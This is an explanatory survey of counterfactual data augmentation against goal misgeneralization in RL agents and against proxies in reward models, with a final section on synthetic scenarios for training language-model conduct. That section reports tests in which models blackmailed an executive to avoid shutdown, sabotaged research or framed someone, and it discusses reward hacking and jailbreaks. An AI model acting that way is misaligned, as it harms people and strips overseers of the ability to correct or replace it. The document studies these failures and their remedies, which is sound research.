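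$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d).$$

An agent has misgeneralized its goal if its reward in the new situation is low and $p_{\text{agt}}$ is larger than $p_{\text{dev}}$ on average. In a small grid, the researchers calculated both for simulated paths. For paths to the place where the goal used to be, $-\log p$ was 14.1 under $p_{\text{agt}}$ and 30 under $p_{\text{dev}}$, so pursuing a goal explains them far better. For paths that wandered at random from an unfamiliar starting point, the values were 72 and 69, so the device explanation fits slightly better. The calculation is impractical for large games, and *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that the definition does not specify how low a reward must be to count as low.

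In the training levels, an agent that wanted the coin and an agent that wanted to reach the end would have earned the same reward. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this situation goal-environment ambiguity and proves that training under it may result in goal misgeneralization. It also cites a proof that an agent must learn the true causes and effects in its environment to be robustly capable there. That proof takes the agent's goal as given, so competence is not evidence that an agent has the intended goal.

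### Moving the coin and the cheese

Langosco and colleagues then trained a series of agents, varying the share of levels that had the coin in a random place. Placing it randomly in just 2% of levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, and larger shares reduced it further. They normally trained on 100,000 levels, so 2% is about 2,000.

An agent that runs to the end sometimes hits the coin by accident, so the researchers also calculated how often an agent would miss a coin it couldn't see. Even agents that had only found the coin at the end missed it less often than this baseline, which suggests that the coin had some influence on them.

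One likely reason 2% was enough is that the coin gives the reward in every CoinRun level, so every level with a moved coin is evidence against running to the end. In the two-feature example from Lin and colleagues, by contrast, neither feature always matched the label, so an exception to one could be noise in the other.

In the other, less encouraging diversity experiment, the agent was a mouse that had to find a piece of cheese in a maze. When the cheese was always in the upper right corner, the agent learned to go to that corner. The researchers then placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner and enlarged this region from size 1 to 16. As the region grew, the agent did better on mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, but it kept using the location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

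In CoinRun, the coin could be anywhere in a few levels. In the maze experiment, the cheese was fairly near the corner in every level, so heading for the corner remained a good start. This suggests that a few levels that completely break the link between the goal and its proxy can help more than many levels that weaken it, although the two games also differ in other ways.

The CoinRun agent had learned two proxies. One network chooses its actions, and a second, the critic, predicts future reward and guides the first network's training. The critic predicted much more reward near the end of a level, with no discernible difference when a coin was visible. The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The agent ran through it in all 114 cases, although the critic's prediction peaked just before the wall. The action network had learned to run right, while the critic had learned to value reaching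 the wall. An editor who suspected only the wall and varied its appearance could have missed the preference for running right. Moving the coin works against both proxies, even if nobody has identified them.

### The reward function does the labelling

Someone who reverses the verdict of a film review in a classification dataset must also change its label. In reinforcement learning, the reward takes the place of the label, and it comes from a rule that stays the same in every level. If an editor moves the coin, the game gives the 10 points at the new position without any relabelling, and only the actions needed to earn them change.

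Moving the coin to the middle of a level therefore resembles a label-flipping edit. It changes the robust feature (the coin's position), and so the correct behaviour, but leaves the proxy (the end of the level) unchanged. Extending the level beyond the coin resembles a label-preserving edit, because the end moves but the best route to the coin stays the same. After either edit, pursuing the goal requires different actions from pursuing the proxy. Adding new enemies and obstacles doesn't have this effect, which is why 100,000 varied levels didn't prevent the failure. Similarly, repeating one edit a thousand times adds nothing to training on pairs.

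Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, define this more exactly. A level fails to separate the goal from a proxy if every behaviour that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the goal. A maze with the cheese away from the corner can therefore still fail to separate them if walls block every path to the cheese, because no behaviour earns the goal's reward and going to the corner is as good as anything else.

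### Average reward and regret

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also explain why levels that separate the goal from a proxy can be too rare to matter. Ordinary training maximizes the average reward over the training levels. Suppose that the total reward in a level lies between 0 and 1 and that a share $\alpha$ of the levels are separating. An agent that always pursues the proxy loses at most 1 in each separating level and nothing in the others, so its average is at most $\alpha$ below the best possible. Real training only gets within some distance $\varepsilon$ of the best possible average. If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, the agent that pursues the proxy is an acceptable result.

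If the maximum score is 1 and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of mazes, an agent that always goes to the corner can average within 0.01 of the best possible score. Suppose the agent is then used on levels where a share $\beta$ separate the goal from its proxy, and pursuing the proxy loses more than $C$ in each of those. Its average score will be more than $\beta C$ below the best possible. With $\beta = 1$ and $C = 0.9$, it loses more than 0.9, despite a nearly perfect score in training.

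The proposed remedy is to train on regret, which is the gap between the best possible reward in a level and the reward that the agent gets there. For a policy $\pi$ (a rule for choosing actions) and a level $\theta$, with expected total reward $V$, the regret is

$$G(\pi; \theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi'; \theta) - V(\pi; \theta).$$

An agent that goes to the corner has no regret when the cheese is there and a large regret when it isn't. *Minimax regret* training aims to minimize the agent's largest regret in any level. In practice, a program called the adversary chooses levels where the agent's regret is high, and the agent trains on them. Rare levels that separate the goal from its proxy then become common in training for as long as the agent fails in them.

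If the agent can see the whole level, some policy is optimal in every level, so the smallest possible maximum regret is zero. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that minimum therefore has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ in each level. Its average reward is then within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible on any mixture of levels, including one in which every level separates the goal from the proxy. This guarantee covers only levels that the adversary could have chosen, and the error grows if the adversary is imperfect.

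The adversary has to compare the agent's reward with the best possible reward. When it looked for low reward instead of high regret, about 80% of its stored levels in one game were mazes where walls blocked the way to the cheese, and the agents didn't learn to solve even ordinary levels.

### What the maze experiments found

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three games on a 13 × 13 grid. They varied the share of separating levels in the training data from 0.001% to 10%, and included 0% and 100% for comparison.

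| Game | Proxy | Levels that separate goal and proxy | Share that ordinary training needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Going to the corner | Cheese anywhere in the maze | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Going to the dish | Cheese and dish in different places | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Collecting keys, which open the rewarded chests | 10 keys and 3 chests, instead of 3 keys and 10 chests | About 10% |

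So the 2% that was enough in CoinRun does not hold generally. The share needed also depends on how conspicuous the proxy is. In the dish game, the agent's input contained the dish's position six times and the cheese's position once. When it contained each position only once, ordinary training was fairly robust even with few separating levels.

The experiments used two kinds of adversary. One keeps a store of 4,096 levels with high estimated regret and trains the agent on them repeatedly. The other also makes random changes to the stored levels, 12 at a time, and keeps the results that have high regret. In the first game, both led the agent to the cheese when only 1% of levels separated the goals, while ordinary training failed. The editing adversary, with exact values for regret, was robust in all three games at every positive share of these levels tested. In the dish game, 1.5 billion steps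 of ordinary training reduced goal misgeneralization less than 200 million steps with most of the regret-based methods.

These exact values came from a program that solved every maze. Most real tasks have no such program, so the researchers also tried estimating the best possible reward in a level from the best score the agent had ever achieved there. With this estimate, the editing adversary did worse than ordinary training in the keys game. When a level has only three chests, an agent rarely opens many of them by chance, so the estimated best score was probably too low, which made the regret look small.

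The regret-based methods also failed when separating levels were absent, because the adversary's edits moved walls and starting positions but never turned an ordinary level into a separating one. In a further experiment, the edits could also put the cheese anywhere or change the numbers of keys and chests, and this produced separating levels even when the original training data had none. This is counterfactual augmentation with an automatic choice of edits, but the designer still has to name the feature to vary or at least allow edits broad enough to include it.

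Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is reliable in separating levels, and acknowledge that it may not be in practice. A program can easily check whether a mouse has reached the cheese, but designers tend to write reward rules with ordinary situations in mind, and separating levels are by definition unusual. If the rule rewards the wrong behaviour in those levels, the adversary makes that mistake more frequent in training.

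### Recombining recorded experience

Robots often have to learn from a fixed set of recordings, without a simulator in which an editor could move objects. Several methods create new data by recombining parts of the recordings. *Counterfactual Data Augmentation using Locally Factored Dynamics* (Pitis, Creager and Garg, 2020) introduced one called CoDA, which relies on the fact that things in a scene mostly don't affect one another. When a robot's two arms are far apart, what the left arm does next doesn't depend on the right one. CoDA can then combine the left arm's movement from one recording with the right arm's movement from another to create a step that could really have happened.

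CoDA works on single time steps:

1. For two recorded steps, it determines which parts of the scene influence one another.
2. It exchanges a part that is independent of the rest in both.
3. It checks that this part is also independent in the new combination, and discards the result otherwise.

The last check is necessary because two balls that rolled freely in separate recordings may collide when combined. If $n$ recorded steps each have $m$ independent parts, they can be combined in $n^m$ ways, so 1,000 steps with three parts give a billion combinations.

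Those billion steps contain no new information about how each part moves. In a version of Pong, where the parts are the two paddles and the ball, CoDA had about the same effect as doubling the data. Adding an equal number of recombined steps to 25,000 recorded steps raised the average success score from 13.2 to 43.8. Doing the same with 250,000 recorded steps raised it only from 78.2 to 85.0.

Recombined steps are valid if the scene divides into known objects and the method correctly identifies which of them interact. In Pong, a neural network learned to do this. In a robot puck-pushing task, the method treated objects more than 10 cm apart as independent. The recorded rewards belong to the original combinations, so rewards for the new ones have to come from a rule or a trained model that also works for them.

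Two years later, *MOCODA*, by Pitis, Creager and colleagues, dropped the requirement that parts be completely separate. The method trains a model to predict each object's next state from only the things that affect it at that moment, then uses the model to generate new steps. The predictions are reliable if each set of causes appears often enough in the recordings, even if the whole scene never does.

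In one test, a robot arm had to sweep two boxes to the same side of a table, but every recording showed it moving only one box while the other stayed in the middle. An agent trained on the recordings succeeded in 0.7% of attempts. An agent trained on MoCoDA data that covered the possible box positions evenly succeeded in 84.0%. The same procedure with a model that ignored which things affect which succeeded in 26.0%. Each figure is an average over three training runs. The researchers relied on knowing that the box positions would matter to get the even coverage.

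*Causal Action Influence Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (Urpí, Bagatella et al., 2024) describes CAIAC, a later method that estimates only what the agent's own actions affect and swaps the unaffected parts of the scene between recordings. A robot's movement towards a kettle can then appear with a cupboard door open or closed, which stops the agent from treating the door as a cue. The swap is valid only if the estimate is right, since a door that the arm was pushing must not change.

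The CoDA and MoCoDA experiments measured how well agents performed with little or incomplete data, so they are only indirect evidence about mistaken goals. Recombination breaks accidental links between objects, but it can only use positions that occur somewhere in the recordings. If the coin is at the end of every recorded level, swapping coins between levels leaves every coin at the end.

### More starting points in the same levels

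An agent can also get more varied training data from levels it already has. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (Weltevrede, Horsch et al., 2026) illustrates this with a cross-shaped grid, where the agent starts at the end of one arm and has to reach the centre. Each of the four training levels has its own background colour and starting arm, so the colour perfectly predicts the correct move. An agent trained from these starts solved all four levels but failed on a new background. If the agent instead trains from every arm in every level, each colour appears with all four moves, so colour no longer predicts the correct one.

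However, letting an agent wander through a level can also create new spurious links, as wrong labels on edited reviews can. The agent estimates the value of an action partly from its own predictions about what follows, and these predictions are poor in places it seldom visits. The researchers therefore let the agent explore for a random number of steps, treat wherever it ends up as the start of a new attempt, and train only on what happens from there.

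The approach was tested in a grid of four connected rooms, with 200 training levels and 200 test levels that differed in the positions of the doorways or the goal. It improved test performance with both training algorithms tried, even though the agents learned from fewer steps. Another method explored more of the rooms but estimated values less accurately and did worse on the test levels. Most of the tasks involved reaching a particular place. The approach also can't separate goals that agree throughout a level. For example, exploring a CoinRun level doesn't move the coin.

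### Finding the features to vary

Most of these methods need someone to say which parts of a scene the goal depends on, and sometimes only the user knows. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Whether this is a mistake depends on whether the designer wanted lines or yellow things, which the training data doesn't show.

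*Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* (Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that asks users which concepts matter to a task. After an agent fails in a new setting, the system generates counterfactual demonstrations to help the user see which concepts may have caused the failure. Suppose a robot has learned to fetch a red mug and ignores a blue one. A demonstration in which it succeeds once the mug is red shows the user that it depends on colour. If the user says that colour is irrelevant, the system varies it in the training data and retrains the agent. In experiments with real users, people understood failures better and the agent needed fewer new demonstrations. Answers may differ between people, since someone with a favourite mug may care about its colour. The system asks only about failures that have already happened and concepts that it can change.

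Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun: Overcoming Goal Misgeneralisation*, try to detect the ambiguity automatically. Their method, concept extrapolation, considers different goals that fit the same training rewards but could require different behavior in a new setting. They report that it overcame the CoinRun problem without any reward information from the new levels. Their company, Aligned AI, sells the method, so the claim needs independent tests. Levels without rewards can reveal that the coin is no longer at the end of the level, but they can't show whether the designer wanted the agent to reach the coin or the end, so that information has to come from a person or an assumption built into the method. For cases where no available level separates the goals, Abdel Sadek and colleagues mention letting an agent ask an expert, at a penalty, when it detects an unfamiliar situation.

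For small tasks, a developer may be able to find the proxy by reading the agent's rules. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trains an agent whose policy is a decision tree, in a grid where the goal is always in the top right corner. The tree solves the grid, but a reader can see from its rules that the agent has not learned the general goal.

Developers could also try to predict which proxies an agent will learn. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach objects of particular colours and shapes in mazes, then let them choose between two objects in 276 new combinations. In about 90% of the pairs held out for testing, a single score per object for each agent correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. Shape influenced the choices more than colour did. Langosco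 and colleagues saw the opposite with the yellow gem, so a ranking of features from one setup may not apply to another.

Some of the agents learned to reach one object and then trained on a different one. They kept their preferences from the first stage, even for features the second object didn't have. When the two objects shared a feature, that feature became more important to the agent, which learned less about the second object's new features. Brown and Young didn't test edited levels, but their results suggest that developers should vary a proxy from the start of training, because levels that separate it from the goal may have less effect once the agent has learned to pursue it.

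## Edited answer pairs for training reward models

In a game, a fixed rule can check whether the mouse reached the cheese. No such rule can check whether an answer to a user's question is good, so developers of language models train a *reward model* to imitate human judgments. People compare two answers to the same question, and the reward model learns to score the preferred one higher. Under the usual Bradley–Terry formula, if answers $A_1$ and $A_2$ get the scores $s_1$ and $s_2$, the probability that people prefer $A_1$ is

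$$\sigma(s_1 - s_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_1 - s_2)}}.$$

Developers then train a language model to write answers that score highly. Any proxy in the scores becomes part of its goal.

### Why the scores contain proxies

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, looked for the origin of such proxies in a human preference dataset used to train many open reward models. In a sample of 2,500 answer pairs, people chose the list 65.5% of the time when only one answer was formatted as a list. The lists may often have had better content, but the data only records which answer people chose. A reward model can therefore fit the data partly by rewarding list formatting, which is easier to detect than correctness.

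They then rewrote answers to add length, list structure, jargon, agreement with the user or vagueness, and asked people and models to choose between versions. Models preferred the structured version 89.5% of the time and the longer one 60.1%. People's preference for lists was similar, but on jargon and vagueness the reward models disagreed with the human majority in more than half of the cases. Averaged over the five features, the correlation between a feature and the preferred answer was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model. People chose flattering answers about 50% of the time and reward models did so about as often, while general language models used as judges chose them 75% to 85% of the time. Each human comparison rests on 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

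Even a small proxy effect can steer the language model. In GRPO, a common training method that *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) describes, the model writes several answers to one question, and answer $i$ gets the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s_r},$$

where $r_i$ is its score, $\bar r$ the group's average and $s_r$ the standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. Suppose four answers are equally good, and the two with lists score 5.1 while the others score 5.0. The average is 5.05 and the standard deviation 0.05, so the lists get an advantage of +1 and the others −1. A gap of ten points would have given the same values.

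The same paper takes its formal definition of reward hacking from Skalse and colleagues. A proxy reward function and a true reward function are a *hackable* pair if some change in the model's behaviour raises the average proxy reward and lowers the average true reward. Replacing correct plain answers with slightly worse lists would be such a change.

### Measuring a feature by rewriting twice

Long answers differ from short ones in ways other than length, so comparing their average scores doesn't show what length contributes. Rewriting each answer to a different length and comparing the scores would show this if the rewriter changed nothing else. *RATE* corrects for the other changes the rewriter makes.

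Let $R$ be the score and $\mathrm{Re}(y, w)$ a rewrite of answer $y$ that sets the feature to $w$, where 1 means present and 0 absent. For an answer that has the feature, a single rewrite gives the estimate $R(y) - R(\mathrm{Re}(y, 0))$. RATE rewrites the result back again and compares the two rewrites:

$$R(\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y, 0), 1)) - R(\mathrm{Re}(y, 0)).$$

The researchers tested this on film reviews with a feature that shouldn't matter, whether the review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to reviews that did. GPT-4o rewrote one of these to start with a consonant and also corrected the typos, which raised its score from −7.6 to −5.6. Comparing the original with this rewrite would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points. A second rewrite made the review start with a vowel again, and it still scored −5.6. RATE compares the two rewrites, so it gives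 an effect of zero. As the researchers added more typos, RATE's average estimate stayed near zero while the other two estimates moved away from it.

The side effects cancel on average if they don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and their effect on the score doesn't depend on the feature. Typo correction meets the first condition. Changing the length may not, since a rewriter can invent material when it lengthens an answer and has to delete some when it shortens one.

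On real reward models, RATE gave much smaller effects than the simple comparison for length, complexity and helpfulness, and larger ones for sentiment. The researchers suggest that the commonly reported bias towards long answers may be mainly a measurement artefact. One reward model built to reduce such biases had improved less on length than it first appeared, and may have begun to penalize complexity. Bharadwaj and colleagues, using the same double rewriting, also found a fairly mild preference for longer answers, at 60.1%. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) reports the opposite bias in mathematics, where its comparison models gave markedly lower scores to longer solutions. Its own model, which separates causal from non-causal features internally instead of editing answers, scored all lengths about the same.

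Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60, so a developer can afford to test many features this way, but someone has to think of each feature.

### Causal rubrics

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* tries to avoid naming proxies. Its method, Crome, asks a language model (Gemini 2.0 Flash) which attributes make an answer to a particular question good, and edits only those.

In one of its examples, a user asks for a table showing two potential causes of global warming. The preferred answer explains how greenhouse gases trap heat and mentions that there are other causes. The rejected one has a less detailed table and refers to a "Table 1" that doesn't exist. The language model lists five weighted attributes: accuracy (0.30), completeness (0.25), clarity (0.20), format (0.15) and conciseness (0.10). For each attribute, it also lists five concrete things that raise or lower it.

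Format is on this list because the user asked for a table, although *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* treated list structure as suspect. Choosing attributes separately for each question allows the same feature to count as quality for one question but not for another.

The language model next worsens the preferred answer and improves the rejected one, changing one attribute at a time. Crome also reuses pairs of answers by matching them with an unrelated question. The question about kettles below is invented.

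| Kind of pair | Question | Two answers | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degraded accuracy | Causes of global warming | The preferred answer, and a copy in which the gases "make the sky brighter" | The original is better |
| Upgraded accuracy | Causes of global warming | The rejected answer, and a copy that adds how the gases trap heat | The copy is better |
| Tie | How to descale a kettle | The preferred answer and its degraded copy | Equally good |

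Another prompt checks whether each edit changed only its target. In this example, it rejected the upgrade for conciseness but passed a degradation for conciseness that also made the answer less accurate. Along with padding, that edit had added the false explanation that clearing trees causes warming because the sunlight is then reflected back.

For a pair whose scores differ by $\Delta$, the usual loss is $-\log \sigma(\Delta)$, with the better answer's score first. Tie pairs instead get

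$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log \sigma(\Delta) + \log \sigma(-\Delta)\big],$$

which is smallest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2. (The paper prints this term with a minus sign in the total loss, which would push the scores apart, presumably by mistake.)

Crome starts from about 60,000 human-preference pairs and generates roughly ten times as many degraded and upgraded pairs, plus about 60,000 ties. It keeps only the generated pairs that a reward model trained on the originals predicts wrongly or with low confidence. A degraded or upgraded pair stays if the model gives the intended winner a probability below 80%, and a tie stays if the model gives either answer a probability outside 30% to 70%. The final training set is about 3.5 times the size of the original. The filter concentrates training on informative pairs, but it also favours wrongly labelled ones,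 because a good reward model's predictions would contradict their labels.

### What the rubrics gained

The main comparison is with RRM, an earlier method that adds a similar amount of data, including pairs in which a relevant answer is preferred to an answer to a different question. The table shows how often each reward model picked the better answer. All three models build on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and compare two answers directly.

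| Training data | Held-out pairs from the same source | RewardBench | RewardBench, safety | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human preferences only | 74.6% | 81.2% | 77.5% | 60.0% |
| RRM | 75.2% | 82.5% | 74.7% | 64.7% |
| Crome | 74.0% | 87.8% | 87.1% | 72.7% |

RewardBench covers chat, safety and reasoning. reWordBench changes its texts in ways meant to preserve their meaning, such as paraphrasing or adding quotation marks. Its makers hadn't released it, so the researchers rebuilt it. Crome did best on both benchmarks, but not on held-out pairs from the same source as the training pairs, where proxies still work.

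Crome's advantage over RRM on RewardBench was only 1.1 points for a reward model built on Qwen2.5-7B. It was 2.0 points when the Gemma model scored each answer separately, but accuracy on the harder chat questions fell from 69.2% to 65.8%. Much of the gain is in safety, where the edits may have helped by passing on Gemini's knowledge of what a safe answer looks like, without removing any proxy. With a weaker editor, Gemma 3 27B, Crome still reached 85.2% on RewardBench and 67.9% on reWordBench. The researchers take this as evidence that the method matters more than the editor's knowledge, though that editor is three times the size of the model it helped to train.

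### Whether ties cover proxies that nobody named

Neither answer about global warming helps someone who asked about a kettle. If the reward model still prefers one of them, the preference must come from something other than how well it answers the question, such as its length or tone. The tie label trains that preference away without anyone having to know which feature caused it. The pairs also include edited answers, so they can cover proxies that the editor changed by accident.

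The argument works if the proxy adds the same amount to the score whatever the question. Let $r$ be 1 if an answer is relevant and 0 otherwise, $q$ its quality, and $b$ equal to 1 if it contains a list. Two reward models could score it as

$$\text{(additive)}\quad r\,q + 0.5\,b \qquad\qquad \text{(conditional)}\quad r\,(q + 0.5\,b).$$

On a tie pair in which only one answer has a list, the additive model's scores differ by 0.5, and training reduces the difference. The conditional model scores both answers 0, so training has nothing to correct, yet the model still adds 0.5 for a list in every relevant answer. The original preference pairs, where answers with lists often win, continue to support this rule. According to the paper, the ties teach a model to reward bullet points only when the content is relevant, which a conditional model already does. Generated pictures pose a similar problem,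 since a model that could recognize them could apply one rule to them and another to real pictures.

A trained network probably lies somewhere between these two models, and the ablations fit that. Every version with ties did better than the one with only degraded and upgraded pairs. Ties with unrelated questions gave the best result on RewardBench. On reWordBench, which tests indifference to style more directly, the best version kept the original question. In that version, the editor rewrote the rejected answer to match the content of the preferred one but keep its own style, and labelled the two a tie. A conditional model can't fit these ties by checking relevance, because both answers are relevant. These pairs are imperfect, though, because the two answers' contents never match exactly.

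Ties also can't change how the reward model treats a feature that all the answers share, such as a polite opening, because no pair differs in it.

The paper's theorem doesn't settle the matter because it covers only the edited attributes, not the ties. It also assumes that proxies stay fixed when an editor changes an attribute, but the paper's diagrams show length changing with clarity, which is the reason for pairing edited answers in ties. Given the constants in the proof, the theorem guarantees exact recovery of even one attribute's effect only when there are more than 80 attributes, and the experiments use five.

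### Edits against named proxies

Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs in which neither answer showed a given feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, and kept the pair's label. This teaches the reward model not to prefer a worse answer because it contains jargon or padding. Retraining cut average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length. Overall accuracy on RewardBench barely changed.

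But disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for list structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for agreement with the user. The researchers call this overcorrection, since the reward models had not favoured either feature more than people did. Overcorrection is likely because the edits always add the feature to the losing answer. If lists win 65.5% of 100 original pairs in which one answer is a list, adding 31 edited pairs in which the list loses lowers their win rate to 50%. Adding 100 lowers it to 33%, and the list becomes a sign of a bad answer. Adding the feature to some preferred answers as well would keep the balance.

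A developer can also search for the proxies automatically. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to suggest which behaviour made one answer score higher than another. An editor adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The suggestion passes if the lower score rises and the higher score falls. Between 38% and 48% of the trained model's suggestions passed, compared with 35% to 38% for GPT-4o without this training.

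For one reward model, the search found six suspicious preferences, including repeating the user's details, assertive wording and precise uncertainty figures. Precise figures can be a virtue when they are justified, so someone still has to judge which preferences are proxies. He and colleagues then added these behaviours to rejected answers and retrained three reward models. As a control, they retrained each model on the same number of ordinary preference pairs. The table shows accuracy on RewardHackBench, which tests for reward hacking.

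| Reward model | Before | Ordinary pairs added | Edited pairs added |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 70.2% | 74.8% | 77.8% |
| RM-Mistral | 70.2% | 76.2% | 78.7% |
| Skywork | 76.9% | 77.6% | 78.0% |

Ordinary pairs alone produced 60% to 71% of the gain. Without this control, the edits would have looked more than twice as useful as they were.

### From better scores to better answers

None of these three editing studies used its improved scores to train a language model by reinforcement learning. The closest test is best-of-$N$ selection in the Crome paper, where a language model writes $N$ answers and the reward model picks one. With $N = 32$, GPT-4 preferred Crome's choice in 45.5% of cases and RRM's in 22.0%, and rated the rest as ties.

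Selection on harmful requests is less reassuring. The table shows how often the selected answer was harmful.

| Reward model | 2 candidates | 32 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Human preferences only | 32.8% | 42.1% |
| RRM | 32.5% | 41.7% |
| Crome | 32.2% | 39.4% |

Choosing from more candidates made the answers more harmful with every reward model, including Crome. Crome reduced the increase from about 9 points to 7. Reinforcement learning usually optimizes against the scores much harder than choosing among 32 answers does, so the remaining faults could matter more in training.

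*Alignment Tampering* (2026) reports a negative result for robust reward models in general. Its test set has two answers to each of 1,000 prompts, one written with the keyword "AI" and one without. An ordinary reward model preferred the version with the keyword 76.9% of the time. Three methods designed to be robust, including RRM, also favoured it, and one that averages several reward models did so 96.8% of the time. Best-of-$N$ selection with these models still amplified the bias. Four external reward models more often preferred the version without the keyword, which suggests that the bias came from the preference data. Crome keeps all of the original preference pairs in its training set, so it could also inherit this kind of bias.

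## Synthetic scenarios for training the conduct of language models

A reward model scores finished answers. Developers also want a language model to behave well throughout a task, especially when it works as an agent that reads email, edits files and runs programs without supervision. To train this behavior, they have a language model write scenarios and good responses to them.

The label for such a scenario is what the model should say or do, usually a full response. Developers have to derive it from some standard, such as a written set of principles. In one invented scenario, an AI system named Claude manages a company's email and reads that a manager will replace it tonight. Claude should carry on with its work, object openly if it has a reason to, and not interfere with the replacement. An editor can change this scenario in many ways.

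| Edit | Effect on the right conduct |
|---|---|
| The system has the name Alex | None |
| The system also has a calendar tool that it doesn't need | None |
| The system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) sets an ambitious goal | None, unless it gives a good reason for different conduct |
| An employee is about to lose a job and asks the system for advice | The principle stays the same, but the response becomes advice |
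| The replacement would also switch off a hospital's alarms | The system should warn somebody at once |
| The manager asks the system to postpone the replacement | Postponing it becomes right |

The name and the spare tool are proxies, and the manager's permission is a robust feature. Stakes are harder to classify. Like the habitat in a camera-trap picture, they carry information, because an emergency justifies a warning that would otherwise be out of place. Varying the stakes at random while keeping every response the same would train the model to ignore emergencies.

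### The blackmail tests and a gap in the training

In 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested 16 language models from several developers as email agents at fictional companies. In one scenario, the model reads that an executive who is having an affair will shut it down that afternoon. The researchers left the model no ethical way to prevent the shutdown. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. When the scenario contained neither a threat to the model nor a conflict over goals, no model blackmailed anyone. Instructions not to use personal affairs as leverage lowered Claude Opus 4's rate to 37%.

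A year later, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) traced the failure mainly to a gap in Anthropic's training. Nearly all the environments that trained the Claude 4 models to avoid harm had been chats without tools. These chats covered varied topics in the same format, much as CoinRun's 100,000 training levels all had the coin at the end. Kutasov and colleagues think that a model in an unfamiliar format falls back on what it learned in pretraining from huge amounts of text, including science fiction about rebellious machines.

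One result supports this explanation. In a test that offered the chance to sabotage research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Misconduct was still fairly common when the AI was called Claude, so the name accounts for only part of it.

### Unused tools and varied system prompts

The closest thing to a label-preserving edit in *Teaching Claude Why* is a change to these chat environments. In most of them, the user's message contains a harmful request or a jailbreak (text designed to get round a model's refusals), and there is little or no system prompt. Kutasov and colleagues added tool descriptions and wrote longer, more varied system prompts, but left the user's message unchanged. The tools were never useful for the request, and a human user was always present, so the edited environments were still unlike the blackmail test.

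They then trained an early version of Claude Sonnet 4 by reinforcement learning on mixtures with and without these edits, and measured its conduct on *honeypots*, which are test scenarios that give a model a chance to misbehave. The model improved faster with the edited environments. In the introduction they write that the edits reduced misconduct "substantially", but in the section on the experiment they call the gain small but significant, which is the safer description. The result covers tools and system prompts together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

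Some of these edits may change the label, because their new system prompts were meant to describe circumstances in which helping with the harmful request would be acceptable. If a prompt does describe such circumstances, the model should respond differently. For example, it should answer a question about lethal doses more fully on a service for hospital toxicologists than in an anonymous chat. A reward that always favoured refusal would train the model to ignore legitimate reasons to help as well as bad excuses.

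### Better responses and different dilemmas

Kutasov and colleagues generated tens of thousands of scenarios similar in structure to the honeypots, in which an assistant has a strong goal and an unethical way of reaching it. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted. The model's average rate of misconduct on three honeypots (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) fell only from 22% to 15%. Changing the responses had a much larger effect.

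They then generated new responses with an extra system prompt instruction, such as to think carefully about the role of AI agents and oppose deception, and removed the instruction before training. These responses contained more explicit reasoning about what was right. Training on responses generated with the best version of the instruction lowered misconduct to about 3%, and using about three times as much data lowered it to about 1%.

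In another dataset, the user faces the dilemma instead. They could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and they ask the assistant for advice. The assistant gives a considered answer. In one example, a security engineer at a power company wants automated defences to act on more of the grid without human approval. The assistant declines to name a threshold, asks what caused an earlier blackout, and suggests ways to speed up the approvals.

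Claude wrote the dilemmas for this dataset, reviewed and improved the prompts, and drafted responses. It then rewrote each response while referring to the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should think and behave. The table shows the results when the researchers left out one of the two rewriting steps. A token is a word or part of a word.

| Added training data | Misconduct on the honeypots |
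|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Scenarios close to the test, filtered for good conduct (30 million tokens) | 15% |
| The same kind of scenario with better-reasoned responses (29 million) | about 3% |
| The same, with more data (85 million) | about 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas (3 million) | about 1% |
| Advice, without rewriting the prompts | 2% |
| Advice, without rewriting the responses | 19% |

Most of the gain on these tests came from better responses. For training scenarios close to the test, better responses lowered misconduct from 15% to 3%. For scenarios in which a user asks for advice, the final rewriting of the responses lowered it from 19% to 1%. With ordinary responses, moving the dilemma from the assistant to a user did little, as misconduct was 19%, compared with 22% without any added data.

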